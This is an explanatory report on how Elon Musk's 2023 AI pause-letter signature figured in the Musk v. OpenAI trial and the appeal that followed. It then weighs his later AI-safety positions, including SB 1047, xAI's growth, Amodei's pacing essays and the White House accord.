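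Gonzalez Rogers referred to xAI in this ruling too, writing that Russell's opinions were not unfairly prejudicial "when Musk has independently pursued his own for-profit AI company". She did not elaborate, but she probably meant that an expert who describes companies pursuing AGI despite the risks is describing Musk's company as well as Altman's. A juror who accepted the third opinion might have thought worse of OpenAI, but might also have wondered why Musk joined the race in the same month he signed a letter against it.

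Russell's signature on the letter would have been a weak reason to distrust him, because it showed that he had been publicly worried about advanced AI well before Musk filed the lawsuit and had not come up with his concerns for the trial.

### The limits on talk of danger

At the trial, Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the subject further by instructing both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity. She said a federal court might one day have to hold a trial about whether AI had damaged humanity, but this trial was not about that question. Fortune (2026) reported that she also remarked that Musk was building an AI company himself despite the risks, and added that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

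Her instruction was consistent with the March order, which let Russell describe misuse and malfunction but excluded his opinion about catastrophe. The instruction also barred most of the letter's argument, since a lawyer obeying it could hardly have read the jury the passages about losing control of civilization.

The judge's instruction probably hurt Musk more than OpenAI when the letter came up. The best explanation for his signature was that he had feared for humanity's future for years, but he could give it only in outline, while Savitt needed just a date and the name of a company.

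Musk still told the jury that he cared about safety. Savitt challenged his picture of himself as "the paladin of safety and regulation", Axios reported, and asked whether anyone else had ever claimed that Musk's meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. The pause letter was harder to challenge because there was no doubt that it was about safety or that Musk had signed it, so Savitt asked about what Musk had left out.

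### Savitt's question on April 30

In his opening statement on April 28, Savitt had argued that Musk waited to sue until xAI was competing with OpenAI, and that he had reversed his earlier support for a for-profit arm. Courthouse News reported that Savitt called this "a tale of two Elons". Savitt also said that Musk "didn't like that one bit" when ChatGPT became a household name.

On April 30, Musk's third day on the stand, Savitt compared what Musk demanded of OpenAI with how he ran his own businesses. Savitt began by suggesting that Musk had changed his sworn account of what he had read in a 2018 term sheet, according to Piedmont Exedra. He then asked about the 2019 and 2021 investments and got Musk to confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, xAI and the brain-implant company Neuralink were all for-profit.

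Asked why xAI was not a charity, Musk said that for-profit companies "can be socially beneficial", according to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He was also asked why xAI had used OpenAI's technology to train its own if he considered it dangerous, and he replied that using other AIs to "validate your AI" was standard practice.

The letter came up during questions about openness. Savitt cited emails in which Musk had seemed comfortable with OpenAI sharing less of its work. In one, Musk replied "yup" to a comment that it would make sense to be less open as AI advanced. Savitt asked whether xAI had made advanced versions of Grok open source, meaning free for others to download and reuse. "No, but it will," Musk said. Savitt then mentioned the letter and asked why Musk had not disclosed his new company. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding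 letter" that hundreds of other people had signed.

The only source for this exchange appears to be *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*, a live post that Robertson (2026) wrote for The Verge that day. TechYes's live blog is a copy of the same coverage. Robertson quotes only a few of Musk's words and paraphrases Savitt's question. Robertson, not Savitt, probably reversed the order of the signature and the incorporation, because Savitt was one of the lawyers on the counterclaims, which gave the correct order.

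Musk's answer may also have been shorter than he wanted. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* reports that he complained during the cross-examination that "few answers are going to be complete" when Savitt kept cutting him off, and that Gonzalez Rogers once admonished Savitt for not letting him answer. However, Robertson does not describe an interruption during this answer. Musk's own lawyer, Molo, could have asked him to say more about the letter afterward, but the coverage gives no sign that he did.

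Savitt had better evidence that Musk kept things from OpenAI. Robertson reported from messages between Musk and Shivon Zilis, a close associate who later joined OpenAI's board, that Musk had asked her to stay "close and friendly" with the company so that information would keep flowing to him. Gonzalez Rogers had described Zilis in the March order as a "conduit" between Musk and OpenAI. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she effectively played that role until Musk started his own AI company in 2023. If so, Musk may have known more about OpenAI's plans than most other signers when he signed the letter, though the trial coverage doesn't connect anything Zilis told him with his signature.

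### Whether Musk's two answers conflict

Musk's trial answer is consistent with his deposition because the lawyers asked him about different things. In September 2025, when explaining why he signed, he cited caution and safety and denied that xAI was the reason. The question in April 2026 was why he had said nothing about xAI, and he answered that the letter committed no one to do much. He could have signed for a good reason and still thought the letter too minor to require a disclosure.

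If Savitt thought Musk had contradicted his deposition, he could play the jury the video of it. A courtroom artist drew Savitt questioning Musk while the video played on a screen, but Robertson's post doesn't mention Savitt playing it when he asked about the letter.

Musk made the letter sound more important in his deposition, where he described it as a way to urge caution about a dangerous technology, than in front of the jury, where he called it "just" a letter. He could honestly believe both, and his remark in November 2023 that he had signed knowing it was futile is consistent with either. But his signature is weaker evidence of how seriously he took the danger if the letter meant less to him.

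He played down xAI in the same way. Robertson reported that he testified xAI was one of several companies working toward AGI and probably wouldn't get there first. This was useful to him because OpenAI's lawyers accused him of suing to help his own company. It was also a reasonable forecast, since xAI's chatbot had far fewer users than OpenAI's.

Calling the letter "non-binding" is a weak reply to Savitt's question. An open letter can only persuade, partly through the names on it, so a signatory's interests matter more than they would with a contract, which binds its signers whatever anyone thinks of their motives.

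The point about the other signatures is better, because Musk was one of more than a thousand people on the list, and readers who distrusted him could look at Bengio or Russell instead. But he was the best-known person on it, and within days Reuters called the whole campaign "Musk-backed" in a headline. He could have told Savitt that his silence lasted only about a month, which would have been a stronger defense than either he gave.

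### The closing arguments

Neither side seems to have used the letter in its closing argument on May 14. Both talked mainly about whom the jurors should believe. Molo told them the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman" and could not win otherwise, Bloomberg Government reported. He reminded them that OpenAI's board had briefly removed Altman as chief executive in 2023 and said even the board had not trusted him.

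Sarah Eddy, speaking for OpenAI, called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates" and said the other important witnesses supported Altman. She also argued that Musk had taken part in many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before he left the board.

The letter would not have helped Eddy much. She was arguing about what the founders had said and written before Musk left in 2018, and a public appeal from 2023 had no bearing on that. Musk's company xAI was more useful to OpenAI's side, which argued, according to KTVU, that he did nothing until he saw OpenAI succeed as a competitor to xAI. The letter could have illustrated that argument, but the lawyers could make it without the letter. Molo had a stronger reason to avoid the letter, because mentioning it would have reminded jurors when Musk founded xAI.

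### The verdict

The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict. She had split the trial into a first phase on liability and a possible second on remedies, and she reserved key financial questions for herself, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

On May 18, the jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Swift, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason (SFist, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict immediately. She said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", The American Bazaar reported.

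Each claim had its own cut-off date, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that the harm Musk complained of had happened earlier:

| Claim | Cut-off date | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2021 | Three years before Musk filed the federal suit |
| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2022 | Two years before he filed it |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | November 14, 2021 | Three years before he added Microsoft to the suit |

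Much depended on when Musk had reason to realize what OpenAI was doing. He had told the court that in 2023 he concluded OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and hired lawyers to investigate. Gonzalez Rogers pointed this out in her March order, when his side tried to use social media posts from 2024 to show that he had no reason to find out sooner. If he had first had reason to know in 2023, all three claims would still have been filed in time. The jurors evidently thought he should have acted on events from years earlier.

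Musk incorporated xAI and signed the pause letter in March 2023, after all three dates, so neither act could decide whether his claims were late. Savitt's theory that Musk waited until he had a competing company might explain the delay, but the jurors didn't have to accept it, because a late claim fails whatever the reason.

OpenAI won on timing, the only issue on the verdict form, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported. The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, whether Musk came to court with unclean hands, or why he signed the letter.

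Musk's credibility may still have affected the result indirectly. The jurors had to judge what he knew in 2018 and later, and part of the evidence was his own testimony about how closely he had read documents such as the term sheet. A juror who found him evasive about xAI might have trusted that testimony less too. No one can tell whether the exchange about the letter had this effect, but it was short, and the jurors took less than two hours to weigh three weeks of evidence.

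### The appeal

After the verdict, Molo told the judge, "Our intention is to appeal," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the decision had created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

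Musk is right that nobody decided whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. He would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before a jury could consider that question again. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings backed by solid evidence, so his lawyers would do better to look for a legal mistake in how the judge handled the time limits.

Swift reported that Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal on May 26. Unresolved claims may have delayed the appeal, because a party normally cannot appeal until the court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were both still open that summer.

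Swift doubted that the trial had helped the antitrust claims, because the jury had heard so much testimony about intense competition in AI. xAI, which Savitt used to question Musk's motives, is part of that competition, so Musk may find it harder to show that OpenAI and Microsoft stifled their rivals.

The letter is more likely to come up again in OpenAI's counterclaims. If those reach a jury, OpenAI's lawyers will have two sworn answers from Musk about it.

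## What Musk has said and done about slowing AI since 2024

Musk had almost nothing to lose from a pause in March 2023, because xAI had no model to stop training. xAI is now a large AI developer, so he would lose something if AI were limited. His positions since then are therefore better evidence of whether his signature expressed a lasting view.

### California's SB 1047

On August 26, 2024, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, and said he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years. Hetzner noted in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (2024) that his support came at a crucial point for the bill. The legislature passed it that week.

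SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them.

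The bill would almost certainly have covered xAI, because a month of training on hardware the company already had would have exceeded both thresholds. xAI had just started training on 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Large training runs typically get about 40% of peak speed, so the cluster could do roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would pass 10²⁶ in 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million.

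Musk was therefore supporting a rule that had a real chance of becoming law and would have bound his own company within months. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. He had filed his federal lawsuit against OpenAI three weeks earlier and may have enjoyed taking the opposite side, but annoying Altman seems an unlikely reason to accept yearly audits and the risk of being sued by the state.

Still, the bill would not have slowed xAI much, because it set no limit on model size. A company with a protocol and an auditor could have kept training larger models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

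### xAI's expansion

xAI kept growing. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which it said it had trained with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models. By the time it released Grok 4 that July, it was describing its Memphis cluster as having 200,000 chips. In January 2026, when it announced $20 billion in new funding, it said it had finished 2025 with the equivalent of more than a million H100s, the type of Nvidia chip it had started with. If these figures are right, its capacity grew about tenfold in a year and a half.

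The merger with SpaceX gave the company more money to spend. Isaac (2026) wrote in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that SpaceX "has been ramping up spending on A.I." SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers.

At their first meeting after the sale, Musk told Cursor's staff that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, took this account from the technology news site The Information and objected that it hardly matters who builds an uncontrollable machine first.

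Musk could answer that the builder of such an AI might still choose what it cares about before losing control of it. He argued roughly this in July 2023, when he said he wanted to make an AI too curious about humanity to harm it. But according to Landymore, he did not repeat this argument to Cursor's staff or claim that his company would be more careful than its competitors.

### Rules that xAI accepted and rules it fought

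In July 2025 the European Union asked AI companies to sign a voluntary code of practice meant to help them comply with its AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with severe risks such as losing control of a model. It said other parts of the act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

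At the end of December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use to train their models. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. In April 2026, it also sued Colorado over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending.

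Neither lawsuit shows that Musk had stopped worrying about dangerous AI, because neither of the challenged laws limits how powerful a model may be. Someone could want a cap on the largest models and still think a discrimination law is badly written. xAI signed the chapter of the European code closest to the concerns in the pause letter, which fits what Musk says he cares about. But the AI Act imposes safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models whether or not they sign the code, so signing committed xAI to less than it might seem.

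The California suit is harder to reconcile with the letter, in which Musk and the other signatories asked labs to make their systems more transparent. xAI sued to avoid publishing a summary of its training data, which is a fairly mild form of transparency.

### The calls he did not join

Musk does not appear to have signed FLI's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The heads of three other large AI labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did not sign it either. They had also not signed the 2023 pause letter, which Musk did sign.

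He could have had good reasons not to sign, such as the vague conditions for lifting the ban. Signing would also have contradicted xAI's open effort to build AI smarter than people.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools that could slow the automated development of AI. All 1,134 signatories worked at companies building the most advanced AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. SiliconANGLE named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the signatories' employers but not Musk's company, though some of Musk's staff may have signed.

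Berkowitz later wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That seems right for 2025 and 2026, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

### Peer review by competitors

Musk made his own proposal that month in an interview with The Economist. He wanted the leading AI companies to talk every few weeks about safety and security, and to give one another a week or two of early access to new models so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company ignored a problem that a competitor had flagged, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was fit for release.

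This is very different from the outside audits and government moratorium in the pause letter. It also differs from SB 1047, which would have let a state official sue. Asked when the companies should start, Musk said "immediately", because AI was moving so fast that even six months was a long time. In 2023 he had asked for at least six months without any larger models.

Peer review would have put Musk's company at some disadvantage, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have seen Grok models before the public did. But it would probably have gained more from the exchange, because a company that is behind learns more from an early look at the leader's model than the leader learns from seeing theirs. In a post on X that month, Musk said he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic" and called it "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026).

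He could also have started on a smaller scale without waiting for anyone. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, though not their unreleased models, through the Frontier Model Forum. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that xAI was not a member.

### "Dario is right"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. About an hour later, Musk quoted it on X and added, "Dario is right." According to Berkowitz, this shocked people who follow the industry. Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening.

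In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, not stop, so that work on the risks could keep up. He expected progress to "still seem fast". He also asked the labs to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and called on democratic governments to regulate and coordinate. He thought US companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them.

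Musk endorsed Amodei's statement without adding conditions or details. He could have meant that Amodei was right about the danger, the slower pace, the evaluators, or all three. Isaac reported that Musk agreed on the need for a slower pace. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, wrote more cautiously that Musk and Hassabis "backed the direction".

The other companies were more specific. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting the evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman acknowledged that precautions such as monitoring had "significant costs" and said pacing would be worth them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

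As in March 2023, Musk was a competitor who was behind and wanted everyone to slow down, but this time the leader, Anthropic's Amodei, had asked for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was suspicious of Amodei for the opposite reason, because his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. The same slowdown can hardly both protect Anthropic's lead and let Musk catch up. Almost any position on pacing will suit somebody's business, so a commercial interest is not enough to show that someone is insincere.

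### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 29 he met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where Musk signed a voluntary accord along with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

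The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to review the results. They also agreed that turning these steps into law over time might make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

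None of these terms limits how large a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the deal as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Zuckerberg had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier and could sign the accord without changing his mind, so Musk's signature is weak evidence of whether he wanted a slowdown.

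The pause letter had asked for outside auditing, so the accord could still become useful evidence. That depends on which auditors Musk's company hires, what it lets them see, and whether it delays a model because of what they find.

### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation on November 30. They included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to help develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen quoted his reason, that only a law could make every company comply.

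Altman and Brockman published a memo the same day in favor of shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen mention Musk only for his support in September. They count eleven weeks since then with no new laws and no real enforcement.

Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model in September over safety concerns. There is no public sign of a comparable step at SpaceXAI.

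### Wanting a limit on everyone

The main defense of xAI's founding is that someone who wants a limit on everyone need not stop alone, and this applies to its growth too. Suppose Musk's first choice is for all the labs to slow down, his second is for them all to race, and his last is for his company to stop while the others carry on. He would then always vote for a binding limit, and would keep buying chips until there was one. Similarly, people who favor higher taxes don't usually send the government extra money, and few others think they are lying about what they want.

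Amodei defends his own company in much the same way. He argues that when many developers can build powerful AI, how each of them builds it matters a great deal. By that reasoning, a careful developer should keep competing while it asks for rules.

The cynical reading is that Musk supports limits because he expects them never to take effect. Praising a slowdown makes him look responsible, and he gives up nothing if no slowdown follows. In 2023 he admitted that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause, which gives this reading some support.

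xAI's growth can't decide between these readings, because a sincere developer and a cynical one would both have built the data centers in Memphis. The evidence that can separate them is support for a rule that would cost Musk something and has a fair chance of taking effect. By that standard, SB 1047 is the best evidence that he meant what he signed, and "Dario is right" is worth very little.

His silence on the superintelligence statement does not fit either reading well. A ban on superintelligence was very unlikely to become law in 2025, so someone who wanted credit for caution without giving anything up should have been happy to sign. Someone whose view had not changed since the pause letter might have signed too. Perhaps he disagreed with a ban, or perhaps signing had become a business risk, since xAI needed investors who were funding exactly what the statement would have outlawed.

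The collective argument explains why Musk would not stop training by himself, but it is a weaker excuse for not taking the many smaller steps a company can take without falling far behind. xAI could have joined the Frontier Model Forum or published a summary of its training data, and SpaceXAI could admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. A developer who wants everyone to be more careful has good reason to take these steps, partly because they make it easier to ask the same of others.

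Amodei's November proposals would be a much harder test for Musk than SB 1047. A wait of 60 to 90 days between models would hurt a company trying to catch up, and a government with the power to block training could block Grok's. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, also opposes the proposals. He called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and startups can't.

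Musk could help with that more than most people who favor a slowdown. He sat to Trump's left at the White House lunch in September. If he argued at the White House or in Congress for a law that would delay his own next model, that would be much stronger evidence that he wants a slowdown than his signature on the pause letter or a three-word post.
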